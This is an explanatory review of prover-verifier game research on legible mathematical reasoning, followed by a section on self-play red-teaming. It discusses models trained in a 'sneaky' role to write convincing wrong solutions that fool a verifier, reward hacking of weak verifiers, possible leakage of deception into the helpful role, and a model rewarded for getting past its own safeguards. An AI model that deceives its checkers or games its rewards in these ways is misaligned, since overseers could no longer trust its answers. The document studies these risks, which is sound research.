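With the smallest verifier, the solutions degenerated. In one sample, the prover had to find the age of Shawna's father, which is 45. The solution repeats phrases about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", starts counting in dollars, and ends with 385. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier may be too weak to check solutions. If it can't tell a sound argument from nonsense, its scores can't steer the prover towards clear writing.

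The paper gives a different explanation for the poor legibility when the verifier is as large as the prover. A sneaky prover that closely resembles its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, so it keeps finding new ones to exploit. Legibility may also be poor because a verifier of this size can solve many of the problems without a clear explanation.

These explanations remain guesses. The team tuned the data mixture only at a thousandth of the prover's compute, and says poor settings may explain the failures at either extreme of verifier size. The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot. Within the middle range, larger verifiers were harder to exploit.

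Kim and Lee saw a similar effect in a preliminary run of their variant. Training with a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) brought only limited improvements in legibility, so they moved to one with 1.5 billion. They judged legibility informally by reading samples, but the result fits the idea that a verifier needs some minimum ability.

### How far do the results extend?

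The 2024 results all come from one set of fairly easy problems whose solutions follow standard patterns. The starting model's earlier mathematics training also made the helpful prover's task easier. Kirchner and colleagues want to try harder mathematics and programming, where a short solution may be difficult to check even when clearly written.

The training also needs a known answer to every problem, so it is limited to problems people can already answer by other means, but a way to check answers is most valuable for problems they can't. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write legibly in subjects without them, but they trained on only one subject and couldn't test this. The method also depends on conclusions that someone can justify in words, so it is poorly suited to tasks like recognising faces, which people do easily but find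 hard to explain.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human study or a reproduction at the original scale. In their small-scale reproduction, Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems. The 2024 figures here are approximate, as discussed above.

| | Kirchner and colleagues | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 80% | 57.0% |
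| Helpful prover | 60% | 22.3% |
| Share of the baseline's gain that the helpful prover achieved | About half | About 27% |
| Human readers | 75 in the main study | None |

The reproduction confirms that the tax exists and suggests that it can be much larger than in the original. It can't show why the tax was larger, because Kim and Lee changed so much of the set-up at once. Their verifier, for instance, had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, which made the two much closer in size than in the original. They suspect that the prover lost accuracy partly because it couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. The reproduction had no human readers, so it didn't test whether people could check the solutions more easily.

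Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied a related question on a much larger scale, without training any provers or verifiers. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, from 12 openly available models. The problems covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave the opening part of each correct trace to a much weaker model and tested whether it could finish the problem. Their measure, transfer utility, is the weaker model's average success over openings of different lengths.

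Accuracy and transfer utility were weakly opposed, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (−1 means exactly opposite rankings and 0 means no relation). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th out of 12 on transfer utility. This resembles a legibility tax, but the pattern isn't consistent. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third on accuracy and first on transfer utility, and the overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17. The models also differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison can't show that training for correct answers made their traces harder to follow.

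Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct, which is closer to the verifier's job. In mathematics, models with higher transfer utility produced traces that were easier to judge. For one weak judge, the correlation between transfer utility and precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. In graduate-level science, no such benefit remained after the researchers accounted for trace length. They suggest that checking a scientific argument often takes facts that the weak model doesn't know and can't work out from the trace. Grade-school mathematics rarely has that difficulty, because a reader can redo every step.

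## Did the two roles stay separate in the mathematics experiment?

Kirchner and colleagues trained one set of weights for both roles, so anyone who has the helpful prover can turn it into the sneaky one by adding a paragraph to the system prompt. It therefore matters how well training separated the two roles. The team tested one aspect of this separation directly. The other evidence is indirect, and the most important piece is a drop in the helpful prover's accuracy that nobody has fully explained.

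### Four meanings of "separate"

The roles could be separate in at least four senses, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Sense | What should happen if the roles are separate in this sense |
|---|---|
| Distinguishable outputs | A classifier that reads a solution can name the role that produced it |
| Prompt-gated behaviour | Without the sneaky prompt, the model makes only ordinary mistakes |
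| Different skills | Training one role neither helps nor harms the other |
| Different internal representations | A researcher can alter the network's internal activity for one role and leave the other unchanged |

The two roles can be easy to tell apart even if they have much in common. If the model began every sneaky solution with "First" and every helpful one with "To begin", a classifier could always identify the role, yet the roles might share every other ability. Conversely, if a sneaky solution differed from the helpful one only by a single wrong product, a hurried reader could hardly tell them apart, even if the model made that error only under the sneaky prompt.

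Behaviour that appears only under one prompt can also rest on a skill shared by both roles. A prover that learns to fool a verifier presumably learns something about what the verifier misses. The model might use that knowledge only under the sneaky prompt but still have it under any other. Tests of its ordinary behaviour would not reveal this, but a new prompt or a little more training might lead the model to use the skill elsewhere.

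Internal representations are harder to infer from behaviour. A network could hold two copies of the same multiplication routine, one for each role, or use a single routine for both, with an internal signal that marks which role is active. Networks of either kind might write identical solutions, so telling them apart requires interpretability work.

### Could a small classifier tell the roles apart?

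To test directly whether the two roles stayed separate, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier, which they call a discriminator, to guess from a solution whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written it. They used a small data set with equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of prover training, so they could follow the two roles through each round.

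The measure of success was ROC AUC, the chance that the discriminator gives a random sneaky solution a higher "sneaky" score than a random helpful one. A value of 1 means it always ranks the pair correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

Under SRC, the reward used for the main results, the roles separated quickly in the early rounds, and the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round. In the last round, the AUC stayed close to 0.5. Under CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

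Every round starts from the original weights, so the prover in the last round never went through the earlier separation. The SRC result therefore doesn't mean that one prover's two roles gradually merged. The last prover's roles never separated in a way that the discriminator could detect.

The discriminator's size also matters, because a very small model can pick up wording, length and layout but probably can't redo the arithmetic. A reader who could check the answers would still often be able to tell which prover wrote a solution. For example, if the helpful prover is right 60% of the time and the sneaky prover 10%, guessing "helpful" for every correct answer and "sneaky" for every wrong one succeeds 75% of the time.

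The sneaky prover may also have been slow to take up its role in the later rounds. The number of training steps before its accuracy dropped below 10% grew from round to round, so in late rounds it spent longer producing some correct solutions, which would resemble the helpful ones. Separate discriminator results for correct and incorrect solutions would show how much this contributed, but Kirchner and colleagues don't report them.

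### Why the team wanted the roles to look alike

Kirchner and colleagues regard easy separation as a problem because the verifier may learn to recognize each prover's style instead of checking the solutions. Suppose the verifier's data contains 50 helpful solutions, 45 of them correct, and 50 sneaky solutions, 5 of them correct. Correct and incorrect solutions are balanced overall, but a verifier that accepts everything in the helpful prover's style and rejects the rest will be right 90 times out of 100 without checking the math.

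A small verifier will probably find a stylistic cue easier to learn than arithmetic. A verifier that relies on style has learned which prover tends to write correct solutions, so the sneaky prover can fool it in the next prover phase by copying the helpful prover's style.

Balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each role would stop style from predicting correctness. This may be hard, since a well-trained sneaky prover writes few correct solutions.

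The results under CGC fit the team's explanation. While the roles stayed distinguishable, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell from round 1 to round 3, and did not start rising until round 5.

Still, the comparison involves only two rewards, which differ in more than how far they separate the roles. A cleaner test would keep one reward and change only the style, for instance by having another model rewrite every solution in the same voice before the verifier scores it. The team didn't run a human study of CGC solutions, so it is unknown whether distinguishable roles also produce less legible solutions.

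Similar outputs are weak evidence that the two roles share a character, meaning a general disposition that shows up under either prompt. The same verifier scores both roles, so once it gives low scores to a style, SRC discourages that style under both prompts, and the roles are likely to converge on whatever still scores well. Two networks with no shared weights would be under the same pressure.

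A difference in style also doesn't show that the roles stayed separate. Under CGC, the two roles wrote in different styles, but both could have relied on the same knowledge of the verifier's blind spots.

### Was the sneaky behaviour prompt-gated?

A developer who uses this method wants solutions in the two roles to look alike, but wants wrong answers only in the sneaky role. The mathematics results suggest that the prompt largely controlled correctness. In the main run, the same weights became increasingly accurate under the helpful prompt but were less than 10% accurate under the sneaky one. The two prompts differed only in the "dishonest mode" paragraph, so the model learned to be helpful when that paragraph was absent.

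Those figures can't rule out leakage, because the helpful prover still got about 40% of its answers wrong at the end of training. Some of those wrong solutions could contain the kind of convincing error that the sneaky prover is rewarded for.

The main human study gives a weak reason to doubt that this happened often. About half of the solutions were wrong, yet by the last round the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. If errors that looked planted had become common, the contractors would probably have missed more errors. But the comparison uses average accuracy over correct and incorrect solutions, so better judgments of the correct ones could hide worse judgments of the incorrect ones.

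### Why did the helpful prover get worse at the end of each round?

Kirchner and colleagues describe the late fall in the helpful prover's accuracy as "potentially due to weight sharing" between the two roles, but they didn't test the idea.

For the human study, the team sampled solutions from the last checkpoint of each round, after the fall. If the published accuracy figures come from the same checkpoints, part of the legibility tax may result from training two opposed roles together rather than from making solutions checkable.

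Weight sharing could lower the helpful prover's accuracy through leakage, where the model starts writing convincing wrong answers under the helpful prompt, or through interference, where updates for the sneaky role damage a skill both roles need, such as arithmetic. Leakage would be a safety problem, while interference would mainly be an engineering one.

The helpful prover's mistakes late in training might show whether leakage or interference occurred. Leakage should produce tidy solutions with one well-placed flaw, whereas interference should produce mistakes more like the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues plot the verifier's scores for these mistakes but don't analyse the mistakes themselves. High scores would not be enough to identify leakage, because a helpful prover could also learn to exploit the verifier without any sneaky training.

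Research on other tasks shows that sharing weights can have drawbacks. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained language models to answer questions by splitting the work between a searcher, which finds documents, and a generator, which writes the answer. They compared sharing one set of trained weights across both roles with training a separate set for each. Both versions used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small number of additional weights.

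The shared version did slightly better early in training, but the dedicated version then overtook it and the gap widened. Park and colleagues suggest that sharing helps the roles learn from each other at first, but later makes their different objectives interfere. Problems also appear late in a prover round, but there the helpful prover became worse than it had been, while Park and colleagues' shared model only fell behind the dedicated version.

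Training one model for both roles can help in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating examples. In *IterSynth* (2026), one 8-billion-parameter model trained as both planner and synthesizer performed better than two models of that size, each trained on one role. This is apparently because both roles require evaluating evidence and judging relevance.

The roles cooperate in both of these experiments, but in the mathematics game one role needs a right answer and the other a wrong one on every problem. Those opposing goals seem to make interference more likely, but the results for cooperative roles can't show how large it was.

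### Over-optimisation as a rival explanation

The helpful prover might have got worse even without a sneaky role. A verifier is an imperfect substitute for a correctness check. A prover trained on the verifier's scores often improves at first, because better solutions tend to score higher. Later, it may raise its score more through features that the verifier overrates than through better solutions. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

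When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover without roles and rewarded it only for its verifier score, its accuracy could fall below 20%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a model with no sneaky role. They trained it to answer medical and science questions, with a verifier grading each answer against a checklist. They compared a weak verifier with a strong one in otherwise identical training runs. The weak verifier agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 76% of judgements in science and 83% in medicine, while the strong verifier agreed on about 92% in both.

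With the weak medical verifier, the model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the final checkpoint. The panel also examined checklist items for which the weak verifier had newly given the model credit, and in medicine the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

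*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a closer comparison, because an exact verifier measured the true reward. The starting model scored 0.731, and 150 steps of training against the exact verifier raised the score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training against one degraded version instead reduced the true score to 0.667, even though the degraded verifier's score was 0.940. A model can therefore get worse while its training score improves, even without an opposing role. One of the four kinds of verifier flaw in the study did no harm.

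Unlike these models' rewards, the helpful prover's reward also depended on whether its answer was correct, which reduced its incentive to exploit the verifier. But some incentive remained, because SRC sometimes favours a convincing wrong solution over an unconvincing correct one.

We can't tell from the timing of the fall whether over-optimisation or weight sharing caused it. Over-optimisation should appear when the prover finds the verifier's blind spots, while weight sharing should do most damage when the sneaky role is being trained hard towards wrong answers. The sneaky prover succeeds by finding blind spots, so both effects could appear together. In the main run, the team stopped each round soon afterwards.

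Kim and Lee saw the same late fall when they reproduced the method with different models and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the fall is probably not specific to the GPT-4 family or to PPO. Their reproduction doesn't identify the cause, because it kept both the sneaky role and an imperfect verifier.

The training method may also have made interference worse. The mathematics experiment used LoRA with rank 1, so the change to each trained weight matrix had to follow a single pattern. If both roles shared those changes, as in the original experiment, the model had little room to adapt to each role separately.

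In Kim and Lee's variant, a separate solver answers the problem, and the helpful role rewrites the solution while keeping its answer. Accuracy did not fall in this version. By the end of training, the rewritten solutions kept the solver's answer for 99.8% of the test set. Kim and Lee describe one translator with two roles, which suggests that the roles shared weights, though they don't say so outright.

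If the two roles shared weights, then training a sneaky role need not spoil the helpful one. The late decline may reflect a loss in the helpful prover's ability to find the right answer more than in its ability to follow its role prompt. But this is only a weak test of whether the roles interfere, because copying an answer is so easy.

### What the sneaky-only provers can show

In Kirchner and colleagues' main training, the sneaky prover needed more steps to fool the verifier in each successive round. The verifier might have been improving, but because the two roles shared weights, the helpful role might also have been holding the sneaky role back. To find out, the team trained provers in the sneaky role alone, with their own weights, against frozen verifiers from five rounds.

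Each attack used one of three rewards: SRC, CGC or the verifier's score alone. Under SRC and CGC, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. Under the verifier's score alone, an attack counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

All three attacks tended to take longer against verifiers from later rounds. The verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to the SRC and score-only attacks until round 4. For the verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded beyond the first round within 8,000 steps.

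So the verifier's growing resistance can't be merely a side effect of weight sharing. A prover can also learn to write convincing wrong solutions without training in the helpful role at the same time. The two roles could still share some skills, because a model that already writes clear mathematics needs little extra training to do so with a mistake in it.

The control removes the helpful role, so it can't show how the sneaky role affects the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues also don't use it to measure whether joint training helps the sneaky role. They could have compared how many steps the sneaky prover needed alone and alongside the helpful role. To be fair, that comparison would have to account for each role getting only about half of the problems in joint training.

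The paper also doesn't report how a sneaky-only prover behaves without the "dishonest mode" paragraph in its prompt. In joint training, the model gets many examples without that paragraph in which it earns reward for correct answers, but a sneaky-only prover gets none. Testing a sneaky-only prover with the ordinary prompt could show whether the helpful training is what limits sneaky behaviour to the "dishonest mode" prompt.

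### The missing helpful-only prover

Isolating the sneaky role's effect on the helpful prover would require a control prover trained only in the helpful role, with the same reward and against the same frozen verifier. Kirchner and colleagues don't report one. Their baseline trained only for correctness had no verifier, and their prover without roles had no correctness check, so neither isolates that effect.

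The main possible outcomes would point to different explanations:

| What happens to the helpful-only prover | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Its accuracy falls late in the round as much as in joint training | Over-optimisation is enough to explain the fall |
| Its accuracy doesn't fall | The sneaky role caused the fall through leakage or interference |
| Its accuracy falls, but by less | Both explanations may be partly right |
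| It learns more slowly than the jointly trained helpful prover | Sneaky training helps the helpful role, perhaps through a shared skill |

For a fair comparison, the helpful-only prover should receive as many helpful problems as it would in joint training, not just the same number of training steps. Another control would pair the helpful role with a harmless second role, such as writing solutions in a different format. If accuracy fell there too, the cause would be playing two roles at all, rather than having to deceive in one of them.

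Researchers have run this kind of control for other pairs of objectives. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), models trained on only one of two tasks reached rewards of 0.62 and 0.78 on their own tasks but did much worse on the other. A model trained on both tasks did not match either specialist. Joint training therefore reduced performance in that setting, but the mathematics experiment cannot show whether it did so for the helpful prover.

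Such a control would also allow a more direct test for shared skill. In one *MAS-OPD* (2026) test, a coder and a tester exchanged their trained policies. Every trained system became less accurate after the exchange, but a system whose roles differed only in their prompts did not. This suggests that the two trained roles had acquired different abilities.

A researcher could take the helpful-only prover, switch it to the sneaky role and count how many training steps it needs to fool a verifier. If it needs fewer than the original model does, then helpful training has taught the prover something useful in the sneaky role.

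A helpful-only prover might learn to mislead without further training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier research in which a model learned to mislead from the feedback of an evaluator who couldn't fully check its claims. The correctness check in the helpful prover's reward should make this less likely. But without a helpful-only run, it is unclear how much of any deceptive skill comes from the sneaky role and how much from being rewarded for convincing a fallible verifier.

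### What the team did not measure

Kirchner and colleagues designed their experiment to study legibility, so they had no particular reason to test whether deception spread beyond the sneaky role. Their paper contains no results on several questions that bear on it:

- How does the trained model answer with no system prompt, or with a reworded version of the sneaky paragraph?
- Is it less honest in subjects other than mathematics, for example when it explains code or summarises a document?
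- Does it learn other kinds of deception more quickly than the original model does?
- Does the sneaky behaviour survive ordinary training afterwards?

They also didn't check whether the network's internals differ between the two roles, which is the only direct way to test the fourth sense of separation.

The paper's discussion of future work raises a related concern that optimising a model's reasoning for legibility could worsen deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its intent. However, this concern is about optimising the reasoning itself and would apply even without a sneaky prover.

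Because of the weight resets, a reassuring result from any of these tests would apply only to provers trained for a single phase. A developer who trained the sneaky role into a model meant for general use would need to run the tests again on that model.

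## What does the helpful role do when the answer it must explain is wrong?

In the 2024 method, a helpful prover fails at its role if it gives a wrong answer. In the variant Kim and Lee published in February 2026, a different model chooses the answer, so the helpful role can defend a wrong one and still do what its prompt asks.

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested splitting the work this way, with a second model turning the first model's rough working into a justification people can follow. Kim and Lee built such a system and called it the decoupled prover–verifier game.

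### A solver, two translators and a verifier

Kim and Lee first trained a solver, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's working in one of two roles:

| | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | The problem, the solver's working and the solver's answer | The problem, the solver's working and the true answer |
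| Must end with | The solver's answer | Any answer except the true one |
| May change the reasoning | No, according to its prompt | Yes, or it may keep the solver's if that looks convincing |

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the field, where it often describes an explanation that reflects how a model reached its answer. Kim and Lee's prompt tells the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether the two final answers match.

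The verifier reads the problem and the rewritten solution, and learns from labels based on whether the answer is correct. As in the 2024 method, both sides return to their original weights each round. Half of the 16,000 training problems went to the verifier and half to the solver and translators, with 16 solver attempts per problem. If an attempt ran past 2,048 tokens, Kim and Lee cut it off and made the solver state an answer. The faithful translator therefore sometimes had to write a proof of a number that the solver's working never reached.

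### On a wrong answer, both roles defend something false

Kim and Lee's theorem resembles the 2024 one. The equilibria in which the verifier moves first are exactly those that meet three conditions, none of which involves the solver's accuracy: the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every correct rewrite, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution.

The two roles have opposite goals when the solver is right, as the helpful and sneaky provers did, but a single text can satisfy both when the solver is wrong. In their proof, Kim and Lee describe both translators in that case as "performing the role of tricking the verifier into accepting incorrect answers". The faithful translator can't correct the mistake without failing its role, because the corrected answer would no longer match the solver's.

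Having the faithful translator explain a wrong answer is harmless at equilibrium, because the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of 0 and neither translator gains anything from writing a false proof well. During training, however, a translator can still fool the verifier, so the theoretical reward would give the faithful translator a higher reward for defending a wrong answer more persuasively.

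Kim and Lee's solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, leaving about 440 wrong answers. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers and rewrote nearly all the wrong ones without correcting them.

The wrong answers help in one way, by making style a less reliable guide for the verifier. A verifier that accepted every solution in the faithful translator's style would be wrong about 43% of the time at the solver's test accuracy, so training rewards it more for checking the mathematics.

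### How the practical reward treats a wrong answer

The reward that Kim and Lee used in training differs from the one in their theorem. It adapts SRC, the 2024 reward based on how a solution's verifier score compares with the batch average. For each piece of solver working and each role, the translator writes four versions. Kim and Lee rescale the four verifier scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With v′ for the rescaled score, the rewards are:

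- −2 if the translation fails its role, whatever its score.
- −2 if it fulfils its role but v′ is zero or below.
- v′ if it fulfils its role, v′ is above zero, and the role is sneaky.
- v′ if it fulfils its role, v′ is above zero, the role is faithful and the solver was right.
- −v′ if it fulfils its role, v′ is above zero, the role is faithful and the solver was wrong.

The last line reverses the sign, so a faithful translator that writes an unusually convincing defence of a wrong answer loses reward in proportion to how convincing the defence is. On its own, this would teach the translator to write worse explanations for worse answers, which would help readers because a weak explanation would suggest that the answer was doubtful.

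The second line largely undoes this. Suppose that four versions all fulfil their role and have verifier scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 before rescaling:

| Version | v′ | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong | Sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | +1.34 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
| B | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| C | −0.45 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −1.34 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, A earns less than B, which is the purpose of the sign reversal. But both earn more than C and D, the two versions that the verifier found unconvincing. This is true for any four scores, because none of them can exceed about 1.73 after rescaling, so the penalty for being convincing is always smaller than the flat penalty of 2 for being unconvincing.

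Kim and Lee train with RLOO, which compares each version's reward with the average of the other three. In the wrong-answer column, this gives A a small positive signal (+0.14), B a large one (+1.33), and C and D a negative one (−0.74 each). The update makes the faithful translator more likely to defend the wrong answer fairly convincingly and less likely to defend it badly. A translator that corrects the mistake gets a reward of −2, no better than the worst defence.

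The reward penalises a faithful translator for being very convincing about a wrong answer, but penalises it more for being unconvincing. Kim and Lee could remove this conflict by dropping the flat penalty for low scores whenever the solver is wrong. The theorem would still hold after this sign reversal, because it is the sneaky translator that forces the verifier to be sound.

### Can the translator tell when the solver is wrong?

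The reward depends on whether the solver was right, but the faithful translator's prompt doesn't include that information. The translator can respond to the sign reversal only if it can spot mistakes in the solver's working.

If the translator can't tell which answers are wrong, its reward is effectively the average of the two cases, weighted by how often each occurs. At the solver's test accuracy, an above-average version earns 0.57v′ − 0.43v′, or 0.14v′. The translator still gains by being convincing, but only about a seventh as much as it would if the solver were always right. The flat penalty for low scores doesn't change.

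If the helpful role can spot some mistakes, it does best under this reward by writing a mildly convincing case for an answer it could recognise as false. This is close to the sneaky role's task, except that the helpful role isn't told to deceive. Kim and Lee's translators probably had little ability to spot mistakes, since they started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which solved only 9.6% of the test problems before any training. A stronger translator would be better at finding errors, so the question would matter more.

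### What the experiment found

Kim and Lee used GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school word problems, and the same models as in their reproduction of the 2024 method, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The decoupled game scored 56.9% on the test problems, almost the same as the solver alone and far above the reproduction's 22.3%.

They conclude that the decoupled game avoids the legibility tax. The accuracy result is real, but it follows almost directly from the design, because the faithful prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer, already placed in the closing line it has to write. A translator that copied the solver's working word for word would also have scored 57.0%, without making the solutions any more legible.

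To establish that the tax is gone, Kim and Lee would need to show that readers can check the translations as easily as they could check the 2024 helpful prover's solutions. They ran no human study but list one as future work. Their evidence for better legibility is that outputs generally became shorter and more structured over eight rounds. The sneaky translator also needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier became more robust.

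The one problem with printed samples gives some reason for caution. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. In round 0, the faithful translation is wordy, but it works out today's 126 books and then adds 42 to get 168. By round 8, it is much shorter and goes from 126 to 168 without showing the addition.

The sneaky translation from round 8 has the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. Every step is true, and its only fault is that it stops before answering the question, so a reader who checks each step will find nothing wrong until they go back to the question. Apart from small differences in wording, the faithful solution differs only in its last line, which doesn't follow from the steps before it.

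Kim and Lee present the shorter faithful version as an improvement, but in their prompt they ask for every step with no logical leaps, and by that standard it is worse than the version before training. This is only one sample.

On the same problem, the solver also stopped at 126 before its training. If the trained solver had made that mistake, a good, faithful translation by the helpful prover would have been nearly identical to the sneaky one that Kim and Lee print.

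### One translator or two?

Whether the overlap affects the helpful role's behaviour elsewhere depends partly on whether the two translators are the same network. Most of the paper's wording suggests they are. Kim and Lee write that the translator "is conditioned on either the faithful or the sneaky role with equal probability", give the pair a single combined reward, and list one group of settings for translator training. But they also use a different symbol for each translator and call the two starting points "policies".

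If the two roles share weights, the translator spends most of its training defending false answers. Half of the examples are sneaky, and about 43% of the faithful half have a wrong answer if the solver does as well in training as on the test. Together, these make up roughly 70% of all examples. The true share may be lower, because the solver had trained on the same problems and probably got more of them right.

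In the 2024 experiment, the same weights also practised both roles, but the prompt told the model which kind of answer to give. Here the helpful prompt covers both true and false answers, so the model would have a legitimate reason to make false answers look right under that prompt. A developer might hope that this behaviour would be "prompt-gated", appearing only under the sneaky prompt, but the prompts would no longer separate true answers from false ones.

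### What separation does for the helpful role

Separating solving from explaining keeps the verifier's preferences from damaging the solver's ability to find answers, because the solver never trains against the verifier. Training also doesn't push the solver to shape its reasoning for a reader, which addresses Kirchner and colleagues' worry that training a model's reasoning to look good might teach it to hide its intent.

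The drawback of the decoupled game is that the helpful role is no longer responsible for being right. The 2024 helpful prover earned its best rewards for answers that were both correct and convincing, so its training gave some protection against false answers before the verifier saw them. The faithful translator explains whatever answer the solver produces, so only the verifier can stop a wrong answer from reaching the reader. If a developer trained the solver badly, or someone tampered with it, the translator would make its wrong answers easier to read without correcting them.

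The reader also no longer sees the reasoning that led to the answer. That reasoning isn't needed to check a sum, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the explanation may not show why the solver reached its conclusion, because the translator can earn its reward with a different argument for the same number.

### What remains open about deception

Nothing in the faithful translator's prompt marks its wrong solutions as wrong, so they are not deceptive in the ordinary sense. The sneaky translator's prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction to avoid it. The two tasks differ even when they produce the same text, and it isn't clear how much training on one would improve performance on the other.

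A model can sometimes argue convincingly for an answer it knows is wrong without being trained to do so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test in which the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and was told to defend wrong ones. It had not been trained for this role. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could exchange up to 12 rounds of messages with the prover and didn't know about the manipulation. It accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). That number rose to 18 (9.1%) when the prompt also told the prover that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The difference is too small to show that the extra instruction helped, and these rates are weak evidence of what a prover could do after training against that verifier.

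On problems that the solver got wrong, the verifier scores both a faithful translation and a sneaky one, so the two could be compared directly, though Kim and Lee don't report this comparison. If the faithful translations of wrong answers became more convincing from round to round, the translator might be carrying over what it learned in the sneaky role, or it might be learning to write better. Training a second translator only in the faithful role, against the same verifiers, would help to separate these explanations. If its translations of wrong answers fooled the verifier less often than those of the translator trained in both roles, the sneaky training would be the likely cause of the difference.

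## What happens when one model trains as both attacker and defender in red-teaming?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. With a language model, this usually means looking for prompts that get the model to give harmful help it should refuse. Some researchers automate the search through self-play, in which a single model is rewarded under one prompt for getting past its own safeguards and under another for resisting.

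Training one model as both attacker and defender in red-teaming is the closest parallel to training a helpful and a sneaky prover together, because one set of weights learns two opposed tasks and a prompt determines which one it does. Other red-teaming groups have given the two roles to separate networks, which allows comparisons that the mathematics work lacks.

### One model, two roles and a zero-sum reward

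The idea started outside safety research. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), one model alternated between attacker and defender in a language game, with a different prompt for each role. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this arrangement to red-teaming in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and called their method Self-RedTeam.

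Each game starts from a seed, a short request that is either harmful or harmless. The model first follows the attacker's instruction and rewrites the seed to make it harder for the defender to handle correctly. The same model then follows the defender's instruction and answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

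The defender gains one amount for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of whatever the defender gets, so the game is zero-sum. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
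|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every game by refusing everything. Both roles also earn a smaller reward, separate from the zero-sum part, for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the seed's original intent.

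In either role, the model reasons before it writes, and neither the opponent nor the classifier sees that reasoning. The defender therefore can't read the attacker's plan, even though they share weights. Hiding the reasoning limits what each role can see during a game, but it doesn't affect what the shared weights learn from playing both sides.

### How can one network learn from opposite rewards?

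The attacker's and defender's rewards always sum to zero, so a procedure that maximised their total would have nothing to improve. Self-play works because training applies each role's reward only to the text the model wrote in that role. After a successful attack, training makes the attacker's request more likely under the attacker's prompt and the defender's answer less likely under the defender's prompt.

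In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores the defender's answer from 1, a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, full compliance with the harmful request. The attacker earns (score − 1)/4 and the defender earns (5 − score)/4, so their rewards always sum to 1. For example, a score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75.

Wang and colleagues write the training objective as the defender's reward plus λ times the attacker's. Because the attacker's reward is one minus the defender's, this sum, taken literally, equals λ + (1 − λ) × the defender's reward. It is constant when λ = 1, and when λ is below 1 it rises only when the defender does better. The attacker can therefore learn only if its reward is credited to its own text.

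When one model trains in both roles, the rewards of one role can swamp those of the other. Liu and colleagues therefore normalise advantages, which measure how much better an output did than expected, separately for each role. They subtract the role's average advantage and divide by its spread. They found this critical for a single model to learn from opposite rewards.

A small example suggests why. Suppose the defender wins three games out of four, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1.

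| | Three defender wins | One attacker win |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, both roles normalised together | +1 each | −1 |
| Attacker, both roles normalised together | −1 each | +1 |
| Defender, normalised separately | +0.58 each | −1.73 |
| Attacker, normalised separately | −0.58 each | +1.73 |

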